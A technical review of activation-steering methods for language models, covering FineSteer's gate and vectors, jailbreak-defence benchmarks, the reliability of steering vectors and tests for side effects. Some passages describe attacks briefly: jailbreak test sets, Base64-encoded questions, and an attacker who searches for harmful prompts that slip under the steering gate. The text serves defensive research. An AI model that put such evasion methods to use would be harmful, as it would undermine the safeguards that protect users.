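This is the share of the centred activation's squared length that lies within the subspace, so it is always between 0 and 1. Suppose the centred activation q − μ is (3, 4, 0) and the subspace is the first axis. The part inside the subspace contributes 3² = 9, the total is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25, and

s = 9/25 = 0.36

The threshold τ comes from the ratios of the training queries themselves. It is their ε-quantile, so if ε is 0.05, about 95% of the training queries lie at or above it. The gate is

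g = 1 if s ≥ τ

g = (F(s)/ε)^γ if s < τ

where F(s) is the share of training queries with a ratio of s or less, and γ is a number above 1 that makes the gate close faster. If 2% of the training queries have a ratio of 0.36 or less, then with ε = 0.05 and γ = 2 the gate is

g = (0.02/0.05)² = 0.4² = 0.16

and the query receives 16% of the full steering strength. A query whose ratio is lower than that of every training query receives none.

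The ratio can separate harmful from harmless queries because a harmless query usually differs from the average harmful prompt in ways that harmful prompts do not differ from each other. Most of the harmless query's centred activation then lies outside the subspace. AlphaSteer instead models the harmless queries, which are far more varied.

However, the ratio ignores distance from μ. A centred activation of (30, 40, 0) also gives 0.36, and (100, 0, 0) gives 1, although it may be far from anything in the training sample. The ratio also becomes unstable close to μ. The centred activations (0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0) give 1 and 0, yet both are almost at the average for harmful prompts. Activations with thousands of entries rarely lie that close to their average, so queries far from the training sample are probably the bigger concern.

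### Conflicting definitions of the soft gate

The gate above needs no general queries, meaning ordinary requests that steering should leave alone. If a sample of them is available, FineSteer can instead fit a logistic regression to the ratio:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ws + b)))

Training fits only two numbers, w and b, so that g is high for queries that need steering and low for general ones. g can set how strongly to steer or, with a cut-off at 0.5, whether to steer.

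The paper's inference procedure defines the gate differently again. Its soft setting uses the ratio itself as the gate, and its hard setting steers fully at or above τ and not at all below it. The definitions disagree about the query in the worked example:

| Gate | Uses general queries | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with gradual closing | No | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression on the ratio | Yes | Depends on w and b |
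| The ratio itself | No | 0.36 |
| Hard threshold | No | 0 |

The choice of gate also affects queries above the threshold. If the ratio is the gate, a harmful prompt with a ratio of 0.7 gets 70% of the full steering strength, while a threshold gate applies all of it.

Weng and colleagues describe their default as a soft gate trained with general queries. Only the logistic version fits that description, so the main results probably come from it. They present not needing general queries as an advantage of FineSteer, but they report no results for a gate fitted without them. Anyone reproducing the method should check which gate the released code uses.

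### Constructing the vector

The second stage needs a preferred and an undesired response to each training query. FineSteer appends each response to the query, records the activation and subtracts:

δᵢ = h(query i with preferred response) − h(query i with undesired response)

FineSteer uses k-means to sort the δᵢ into K clusters, rather than averaging them all into one vector as an ordinary difference of means would. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. FineSteer sets K automatically with the Calinski–Harabasz index, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart. The final centres, c₁ to cₖ, are the prototypes, which then stay fixed.

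For a new query, the vector is a weighted average of the prototypes plus a correction:

v(q) = Σ αⱼ(q)cⱼ + Uβ(q)

The weights come from the same kind of calculation that an attention head uses to weight tokens:

α(q) = softmax( (W_K C)ᵀ(W_Q q) / √dₖ )

C holds the prototypes as columns. The learned matrices W_Q and W_K convert the query and the prototypes into shorter vectors of dₖ numbers. Each prototype's score is the dot product of its shorter vector and the query's. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

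FineSteer adds a correction because a weighted average of the prototypes cannot leave the region between them. The columns of U are the first 10 to 15 principal components of the δᵢ, and β is a small neural network that outputs one coefficient per component. Performance was stable across the numbers of components that Weng and colleagues tried.

Suppose there are two prototypes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first scores 1.1 higher than the second. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If U has the single column (0, 0, 1) and β outputs 0.2, then

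v = 0.75 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25, 0.2)

With the gate at 0.16 and a strength of 2, FineSteer adds 0.32 times this vector, or (0.24, 0.08, 0.064), to every token.

Training adjusts W_Q, W_K and the network β, together called Θ, to reduce

L = (1/M) Σ ‖v(qᵢ) − δᵢ‖² + ρ‖Θ‖²

where M is the number of training queries and ρ sets the penalty on large weights. The loss does not involve any text that the language model generates while steered.

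The second stage's squared-error loss is lowest when v(q) equals the average difference among queries with similar activations. If a query's activation carries no information about the right correction, the best prediction for every query is the ordinary difference of means. FineSteer can therefore improve on a fixed vector only to the extent that the right correction is predictable before the model begins to answer.

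The evidence that corrections form clusters is thin. Weng and colleagues plotted the TruthfulQA differences for Llama 3 with UMAP, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and saw several dense regions joined by bridges, and some isolated groups. They interpret the dense regions as different kinds of error, such as misconceptions and faulty logic, but do not report which questions fell into which region. UMAP can also exaggerate gaps in data that vary continuously.

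### Results on truthfulness

The truthfulness test used 408 TruthfulQA questions for training and 409 for testing. A GPT-4 model judged each answer against lists of correct and incorrect ones. The table gives the share of answers it judged truthful.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 41.08% | 45.48% | 48.41% | 58.92% |
| Inference-time intervention | 45.97% | 50.37% | 47.92% | 61.37% |
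| CAST | 47.19% | 50.32% | 48.17% | 60.23% |
| AlphaSteer | 50.37% | 51.83% | 48.66% | 61.86% |
| BiPO | 47.95% | 48.90% | 47.92% | 62.59% |
| TruthFlow | 50.61% | 54.77% | 49.88% | 66.01% |
| FineSteer | 54.79% | 62.35% | 54.28% | 70.90% |

FineSteer came first in all four models. Its largest lead over TruthFlow was 7.6 points, or 31 questions, in Llama-3-8B. TruthFlow is the most informative comparison here because CAST and AlphaSteer were designed for refusal, which put them at a disadvantage.

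TruthFlow reached 64.8% with Llama-3-8B in its original tests, which is much higher than its score here and also higher than FineSteer's. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4 as the judge, and the unsteered model also scored higher in their tests (52.3% against 45.5% here).

A second measure, BLEURT, helps to check whether the rerun of TruthFlow was fair. It scores answers automatically, without GPT-4, by whether they are closer to the correct or the incorrect references. TruthFlow's original and rerun BLEURT scores differ by less than a point for both Llama-3-8B (62.6% and 61.7%) and Gemma-2-9B (69.0% and 68.7%), so the rerun looks sound. FineSteer still leads, but by less than with the GPT-4 judge. Its lead is 4.8 points in Llama-3-8B and between 1.4 and 2.6 points in the other models.

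More seriously, Weng and colleagues do not report how informative FineSteer's answers were, so part of the gain in truthfulness could come from evasive replies. Wang and colleagues measured both truthfulness and informativeness, and found that TruthFlow made Llama-3-8B's answers slightly more informative. FineSteer may also make answers more informative, but its truthfulness scores do not measure this.

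Results also depend on the steering strength, which Weng and colleagues chose from five values between 1.5 and 3.5 without saying which questions they used to choose it. Llama 3 improved steadily up to a strength of 4, whereas Qwen2.5 performed well only between 2 and 3 and deteriorated sharply above that. Qwen2.5 scores 48% without steering, so its reported near-zero score at a strength of 1.5 is hard to explain unless the plotted score is the gain over the unsteered model.

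### Attack resistance and its cost to ordinary use

For the jailbreak test, Weng and colleagues used Sheng and colleagues' 700 test prompts, 100 for each of seven types of attack. None of these types appears in Sheng and colleagues' training data, so the test measures resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The harmless questions in the table are the dangerous-sounding ones used to test AlphaSteer.

| Model and method | Attacks defended | Harmless questions answered | MATH | GSM8K |
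|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 49.43% | 92.8% | 51% | 87% |
| with TruthFlow | 83.00% | 66.4% | 28% | 74% |
| with BiPO | 99.00% | 8.4% | 3% | 16% |
| with AlphaSteer | 91.29% | 88.0% | 55% | 91% |
| with FineSteer | 98.14% | 90.6% | 52% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 20.57% | 96.4% | 76% | 97% |
| with TruthFlow | 97.85% | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| with BiPO | 99.71% | 7.2% | 36% | 41% |
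| with AlphaSteer | 97.43% | 95.7% | 74% | 95% |
| with FineSteer | 99.28% | 96.0% | 75% | 95% |

BiPO stopped six more attacks out of 700 than FineSteer in Llama-3.1-8B, but it did so by making the model refuse almost everything that sounded dangerous. TruthFlow had a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither method has a gate, so a vector that produces refusals also acts on arithmetic problems. TruthFlow was also not designed for this task.

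The closest competitor is AlphaSteer, which also has a gate. FineSteer stopped 48 more attacks than AlphaSteer in Llama-3.1-8B, 34 of them of a single type, but only 13 more in Qwen2.5-7B. The two methods did about equally well on ordinary tasks. Their scores on the mathematics sets differed by one to three points, which is only one to three questions because each set has 100.

On Gemma-2-9B, the defence rates of FineSteer, TruthFlow, AlphaSteer and BiPO were all between 98.0% and 98.9%. Weng and colleagues report no results on ordinary tasks for this model, so there is little basis for preferring one method over another there.

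The CAST scores match those in the AlphaSteer paper for every attack and model, so Weng and colleagues probably reused them, although the two papers name different judge models. The seven scores for Llama-3.1-8B average 83.14%, but Sheng and colleagues report 80.6%. Weng and colleagues did not test CAST on ordinary tasks.

### Data, training time and latency

FineSteer's clearest advantage over AlphaSteer is that it needs fewer general queries for training. Weng and colleagues retrained both methods on 2,000 general queries, a sixth of the number they give for standard AlphaSteer. With AlphaSteer, the share of harmless questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 88.0% to 60.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share fell from 95.7% to 70.4%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 95% to 55%. FineSteer's results changed by less than one point on the harmless questions and by at most three points on mathematics.

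The likely reason is that AlphaSteer has more to estimate. It needs enough general queries to cover every direction that ordinary activations occupy, while FineSteer's logistic gate has only two parameters to fit. With a large sample, AlphaSteer works well even when that sample omits a subject. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from its training data, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen2.5-7B.

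Another experiment by Sheng and colleagues supports keeping the gate simple. Replacing AlphaSteer's linear map with a two-layer neural network raised the defence rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 91.9% to 93.4% but cut the share of harmless questions answered from 91.2% to 63.6%. They attribute this to overfitting. FineSteer also contains a small neural network, but it affects only the vector's direction. If it overfits, the gate can still block the bad vector on ordinary requests.

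Training is cheap for all the methods except BiPO, which took 8,951 seconds, or about two and a half hours, spread over four GPUs. The other measurements are:

| Method | Training time | Training memory | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | 70 s | 27.5 GB | 40.38 ms |
| FineSteer | 113 s | 16.2 GB | 40.43 ms |
| TruthFlow | 156 s | 17.7 GB | 40.49 ms |

The differences in time per token are too small to matter in practice. Weng and colleagues give no figure for the unsteered model, so the table does not show how much steering slows generation. The slowdown should be small, because FineSteer does most of its extra computation once per query and then only adds a vector at each token.

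### Removing one stage at a time

Weng and colleagues tested each stage of FineSteer in Qwen2.5-7B by removing it. One version replaced the per-query vectors with a fixed difference of means. The other applied the per-query vectors to every query at full strength.

| Version | Truthful answers | Attacks of one type defended | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.41% | 4% | 97% |
| Gate with a fixed vector | 50.86% | 88% | 94% |
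| Per-query vectors without a gate | 54.77% | 97% | 34% |
| Full FineSteer | 54.28% | 97% | 95% |

The gate is essential for ordinary use because the per-query vectors can impair performance on their own. Without the gate, GSM8K accuracy fell from 97% to 34%. Adding it restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, with a loss of only two truthful answers out of 409.

The per-query vectors matter less, though they seem to help. Replacing them with a fixed vector lowered truthfulness from 54.28% to 50.86%, a loss of 14 questions, and let through nine more attacks out of 100. Chance could account for much of the 14-question difference, and this comparison covers only one model. FineSteer's larger gain in Llama-3-8B might provide stronger evidence, but there is no fixed-vector version for that model.

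It is also unclear which part of the second stage produces the gain, because Weng and colleagues did not test the prototypes and the correction separately. A single average vector plus a learned correction might work just as well, in which case the clustering and attention would be unnecessary.

### Untested uses and attacks

All the evidence that FineSteer preserves ordinary performance comes from the jailbreak setting, where the gate's task is fairly easy because school mathematics problems differ from harmful prompts in many ways. But a question that invites a misconception can look just like any other factual question, so a gate for truthfulness may open on much of ordinary use. Weng and colleagues did not measure how the truthfulness version affects mathematics, instruction-following or factual questions outside TruthfulQA. TruthFlow learns from the same kind of data and had near-zero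 gains on other question sets, which is a reason for caution.

The FineSteer paper also does not test an attacker who targets the gate. It acknowledges that someone could search for harmful prompts with a low subspace energy ratio, which would pass without steering. High defence rates on ready-made attacks do not show how hard such a search would be. Sheng and colleagues ran a related test on AlphaSteer, using an attack optimised with full access to the steered model. AlphaSteer defended against 95.5% of attempts, compared with 79.5% for an ungated refusal vector and 57.5% for the unsteered model. FineSteer needs at least the same test before anyone relies on it against determined attackers.

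Fixing the vector before the answer begins could also be a weakness in long responses. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) introduces DynaSteer, which updates its steering vectors as the model reasons, and compares it with TruthFlow in Qwen3-1.7B. DynaSteer solved 82.9% of GSM8K problems and TruthFlow 79.2%. On a harder set of 500 mathematics problems, the scores were 74.8% and 69.0%. Timing may explain only part of the gap, because the methods differ in other ways and TruthFlow was originally designed for short factual answers. FineSteer also fixes its vector before the answer begins, and its tests did not include steering to improve a long chain of reasoning.

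The FineSteer experiments use only models with three to nine billion parameters. The baselines are other steering methods and DoLa, which chooses tokens by contrasting the model's later layers with its earlier ones. None of the baselines uses prompting, fine-tuning or pruning, so the results show FineSteer's lead only over other methods that intervene while the model runs. There is little outside evidence, and even the 23-method comparison by Yang and colleagues leaves out FineSteer and its four main rivals, TruthFlow, AlphaSteer, CAST and BiPO.

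## Testing whether steering works reliably

Most of the results so far are averages over a set of test prompts. An average can rise even when steering shifts the model's responses to many of the prompts in the wrong direction. The test prompts also usually resemble the ones used to compute the steering vector. Researchers test reliability by measuring the effect of steering on each prompt separately, then changing the prompts and measuring again.

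### Measuring the effect on each example

The usual test asks a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the target behaviour. The model's leaning towards the behaviour is the difference between two logits:

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

The effect of steering on that question is the change in m:

Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

If Δm is negative, steering moved the model away from the behaviour, and researchers call the example anti-steerable. Suppose steering changes m by +3 on seven questions and by −2 on three. The mean effect is (21 − 6)/10 = +1.5, even though steering moved the model in the wrong direction on 30% of the questions. Reporting the share of anti-steerable examples alongside the mean shows how often this happens.

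Δm measures the effect of steering at only one strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measure m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope the steerability. A slope near zero means the vector does nothing useful. If m is −2, 0 and 1 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5.

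Neither number shows whether the answer changes. With two possible answers, the probability of the target answer is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Increasing m from −4 to −2 raises this probability from 2% to 12%, so the other answer is still much more likely. An equal increase from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%, which makes the target answer the more likely one.

### Behaviours that resist steering

Tan and colleagues were the first to study this variation systematically. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets, covering personality traits, risky attitudes, sycophancy and truthfulness. In every dataset, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. Several datasets had almost as many questions with negative steerability as with positive. For many behaviours, the median steerability was so low that Tan and colleagues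 call them unsteerable.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "B" rather than "A", or "Yes" rather than "No". Balancing the answers in the training examples did not prevent this. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter does not help either, because the correction adds the same constant to m with and without steering, and the constant cancels in Δm. The answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

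The same vectors worked reasonably well after a change of prompt. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and compared steerability before and after. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though steering was weaker on average under the new prompts. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a limitation because people often want steering to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

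Steerability also depended more on the behaviour than on the model. The rank correlation between the two models' results was 0.77, despite their different sizes and training.

### What predicts reliability

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the model's activations to look for the cause of unreliable steering. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Steering moved about a third of all examples the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

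Changing the format of the contrastive pairs made little difference. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, which varied in whether the prompt contained an answer, an instruction or five worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but all seven formats raised the average and none was clearly best.

Two properties of the training activations did predict success. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final steering vector. If two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the steering vector is their mean, (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector represents neither pair well.

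The other property is how well the two sets of activations separate along the vector:

d′ = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / spread within each set

Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable examples. Bas and Novak found that the distance between the two sets does not predict success, but this need not contradict the d′ result, because distance alone ignores the spread. A distance of 10 with a spread of 10 gives a d′ of 1 and a lot of overlap, while a distance of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap.

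More training data cannot fix poor agreement. Braun and colleagues got nearly the same vector from every random sample of 200 to 500 examples (cosine similarity above 0.99), whereas vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely. A large sample therefore gives a precise average, but the individual differences may still point in different directions from it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that a constant shift is too simple for many behaviours. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, but both measures can be calculated before steering with very little compute.

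### Whether the vector follows the meaning or the letter

Later work showed that the answer-format problem can be worse than a bias. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms, in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters in the test questions and left the vectors unchanged. A vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now means "expected".

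Instead, the vectors mostly pushed the model towards the old letters. With the original labels, steering moved the score by 4.63 more than random vectors did. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the old letters was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. In two of the five, steering moved the model away from the intended meaning.

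This problem varied by model and task. Vectors for judging everyday actions as good or bad followed the meaning, and Qwen2.5-7B followed letters less than the other three models did. Where the problem occurred, it was hard to fix. Most of the letter effect came from a component with 15% of the vector's squared length, but removing it did not make the vector follow the meaning any better.

Multiple-choice scores also may not predict how steering changes written answers, so claims about written answers need to be tested on written text. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for three behaviours on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector greatly raised the score for choosing the refusing option but did not increase refusal in written answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made written answers more sycophantic. Only the hallucination vector worked in both formats.

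### FaithSteer-BENCH: one setting under changing conditions

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test whether steering still works under the kinds of change that a deployed system would meet. They choose each method's strength once, using separate calibration questions, and keep it for all later tests. This prevents researchers from retuning the strength for each new condition, which an operator could not do without knowing what users will type.

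The benchmark covers eight behaviours and four kinds of vector: one from a difference of means, two from principal components and one from a linear probe. The main score is the average probability that the model gives the target answer. To pass on unchanged questions, a method must score at least 0.70, beat the unsteered model's score by at least 0.15 and raise accuracy by at least 0.05. Its effect must also vary little between questions. A separate pass/fail check covers side effects on general ability.

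The stress gate uses the retention, which is the score under the changed condition divided by the score on unchanged questions. A method passes if its lowest retention across six changes is at least 0.80. One change builds the vector from only 10% of the examples. The others alter the prompt:

- a system prompt gives the model a role in an evaluation of steering
- an instruction tells the model to take a particular stance
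- the answer labels become 1 and 2 in place of A and B
- a Chinese translation replaces the English question
- Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, hides the question's wording

The full set of stress results covers refusal only, with the difference of means and the probe vector.

| Model | Vector | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Lowest retention |
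|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference of means | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Probe | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Difference of means | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B | Difference of means | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
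| Gemma-7B | Probe | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.72 |

All eight combinations failed the control gate before any stress test began. The published scores for the other seven behaviours do not meet all the conditions either. The closest result came from the difference-of-means vector for hallucination in Gemma-7B, which raised the score by 0.14, just short of the threshold. Steering raised most scores on unchanged questions, but no gain was both large enough and even enough to pass. The principal-component vectors were even weaker on refusal, and lowered the score in Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.65 to about 0.60.

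Only the difference-of-means method in Gemma-7B passed the stress gate, but this is weak evidence that it steers reliably. Its score fell to 0.48, about chance level for two answers. It passed because the gate measures the share of the starting score that a method retains, and this method started at only 0.58. Any method that starts below 0.625 can fall to 0.50 and still pass.

The Base64 results also need an unsteered comparison, which Ding and colleagues do not report. These are small, older models, and if they could not decode the questions, they would have guessed with or without steering. In that case, we could not learn anything about the vector from the drop. A better measure would subtract the unsteered score from the steered score under the same condition.

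The other changes had smaller and less consistent effects. With the difference of means, translation into Chinese lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.56 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the role prompt raised it from 0.75 to 0.86 in Llama-2-13B-Chat. Using a tenth of the examples changed the refusal scores by no more than 4%. Judging by the accuracy figures, the refusal test appears to have had only 50 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

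### Finding the cause of a failure

Several faults can produce a weak or erratic effect, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | How it shows in the output | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent difference vectors | The average improves, but many answers move the wrong way | Compare each pair's difference with the steering vector, and compute d′ |
| A concept that is not a single direction | Only some forms of the behaviour appear, or none at any strength | Compare a linear readout with a non-linear one, and look for clusters among the differences |
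| Wrong layer | The text hardly changes, or changes in unrelated ways | Generate text while steering at several layers |
| Excessive strength | The text repeats itself, drifts off topic or stops making sense | Plot the target effect and coherence against strength |
| Interference between vectors | One behaviour fades or takes over when a second vector is added | Test each vector alone and together, and compare their lengths and angles |

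*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a concept is badly represented or the layer is badly chosen. The method applies the model's output matrix to the activations at every layer and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. It then repeats the count after a small trained neural network has transformed the activations. If the count is high only with the network, the information is present but not in a form that a difference of means can use. If both counts are low, the layer probably does not represent the concept yet.

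At layer 15 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, the network could read all five concept types tested, but the direct readout got none right. Steering for these concepts at the middle layer accordingly did little or nothing. In Billa's test, steering changed the answer "London" to "Paris" at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer. Refusal, however, was already easy to separate at the middle layer of a small Llama model. The usual advice to steer at the middle layers may therefore work better for attitudes than for facts.

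Across 24 pairs of categories, a pair's highest direct-readout score at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The correlation was only 0.18 when Billa compared dissimilar tasks, such as arithmetic and geography. The score also covers only single next words, so testing whether steering produces a style or an attitude still requires generating text.

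Some styles seem unsuited to steering that adds the same vector at every token. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Bullet points, formal tone and capital letters were among the easiest to produce. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions, which affect some parts of a text more than others, were among the hardest. Many vectors also weakened when the task changed from the short questions used for tuning to emails and summaries.

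Raising the steering strength can make a multiple-choice metric overstate how well steering works. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts did not respond to steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, so the prompts counted as steerable, but it often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

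### Interference between several vectors

An operator may want a model to be both concise and expert in tone, and the simplest approach is to add both vectors. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of −0.45 between these two at one layer. If both vectors have length 1, the push along each direction is

1 + (−0.45) = 0.55

so each loses almost half its strength. Casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46, which raises the push along each to 1.46 and risks overdoing both. If the lengths differ, the longer vector dominates the sum.

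Adding each vector at a different layer may help when steering several behaviours at once. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, steered the language and length of answers together by adding each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, and combining them became less reliable at later layers, where their similarity rose. *SYNC* (2026) similarly attributes the benefit of separate layers to the behaviours disturbing one another's activations less.

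Applying vectors at separate layers only partly solves the problem of combining them. Subbiah and colleagues tested this approach and three ways of combining vectors at one layer, including making the vectors orthogonal first. Every method became less effective at expressing the traits as the number of vectors grew. Language and length are unusually independent, whereas two writing styles often affect the same word choices. The final combination therefore needs its own test, even after each vector has been tuned separately.

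### Why steering needs random-vector controls

Adding any vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone can change its answers. To measure this effect, researchers add a random vector with the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and tokens. In n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with any fixed direction. For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a random vector contains almost none of the intended direction.

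A random steering vector can have a substantial effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector at a strength of 16 lowered a measure of social content in generated stories by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this control, the real vector raised the measure by 23.7 points and its negative lowered it by 17.8. Compared with the unsteered model, the changes would have been about +17 and −24 points, making the suppression look stronger than the promotion.

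The effect of steering in a random direction varies by model and task. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found modest gains from random directions on a jailbreak test, MMLU and a repetition task. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, found that a randomly chosen plane had little or no effect in five of six models.

One random vector is a weak control, because it may be unusually harmless or harmful by chance. A steering vector that was no better than random would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones. Random directions may also be too easy to beat, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Gao and colleagues therefore also used random vectors that matched this pattern of variation. Anthropic addressed the same concern for Mythos 5 with control vectors built from unrelated sentence pairs.

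An exploratory test on Qwen2.5-7B shows how a control can change the conclusion. The test started with a version fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. Subtracting the clean model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's gave a direction for the bad behaviour. The experiment removed this direction from the fine-tuned model and added it to the clean one. A language model then judged the answers to 15 medical questions without being told which condition had produced them.

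| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Clean model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Clean model, random vector added | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Removing the direction weakened the behaviour, so the direction is probably responsible for part of it. Adding it to the clean model reduced the number of safe answers by five, while adding a random vector of the same length reduced it by two. The real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random vector, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 15 questions.

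On the multiple-choice score, the margin in favour of safe answers fell from 25.1 to −0.2 with the real direction and only to 19.9 with the random vector. The direction therefore had a specific effect on the choice between fixed options, but hardly any on the advice the model wrote.

Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the clean model into the fine-tuned one, while both processed the same prompt, worked much better than removing the single direction. This method drew on work on function vectors, in which researchers transfer the outputs of selected heads from one prompt to another to make a model perform a task. On a larger set of 36 questions, copying the outputs raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27, compared with 10 after removing the single direction and 30 for the clean model. A single direction apparently could not capture everything the behaviour depended on.

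## Measuring what else steering changes

A steering vector that reliably produces its target effect can also have unwanted side effects. Most studies check for these with a fluency measure and a knowledge test such as MMLU. A steered model can pass both and still be more likely than before to help with harmful requests, so tests for side effects need to cover more kinds of behaviour.

### A test plan

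In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide what steering should leave unchanged into three groups. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity covers behaviour close to the target, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to stop a model from refusing harmless ones. Robust specificity covers the same behaviour on changed inputs, such as harmful requests inside a jailbreak. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

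A plan that covers all three groups needs at least these tests:

| Property | Test | How damage can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity and a coherence rating | Repetitive text has low perplexity |
| Knowledge | MMLU, with written reasoning | One-letter answers do not exercise longer writing |
| Reasoning | GSM8K or harder problems | A model that scores near zero unsteered cannot get worse |
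| Instruction following | Instructions a program can check, such as a length limit | The test instructions resemble the target behaviour |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Plain requests, and the same requests in a jailbreak | The test uses plain requests only |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | Everyday questions rarely trigger a refusal |
| Bias | Questions that invite stereotypes, and toxic statements to agree or disagree with | Evasive answers look unbiased |
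| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, scored for informativeness too | Evasive answers look truthful |

Each test should use the layer, strength and tokens planned for real use, and should be repeated on the unsteered model and on the model steered with a random vector of the same length. Small test sets are a common weakness. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is enough to hide a serious loss.

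### What feature steering can cost

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows why knowledge tests should include written reasoning. The study tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for steering a model from a plain description of a behaviour, such as "be funny". The tool generates contrasting examples, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features. Two Llama models reasoned in writing before answering each of 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The researchers repeated this for 14 styles, and a language model rated the behaviour and coherence of each response.

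| Model | Condition | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Merely asking for the style in the prompt cost no accuracy (66.2% and 86.9%), although it changed the behaviour less.

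The drop in accuracy depended on the style. In the smaller model, steering for an educational tone cut accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, and steering for humour cut it to 32.2%. Steering for concise answers left it at 60.8%. Academic questions already bring out some styles, such as a professional tone, so steering had little room to increase them, which explains why the average gain in behaviour looks small.

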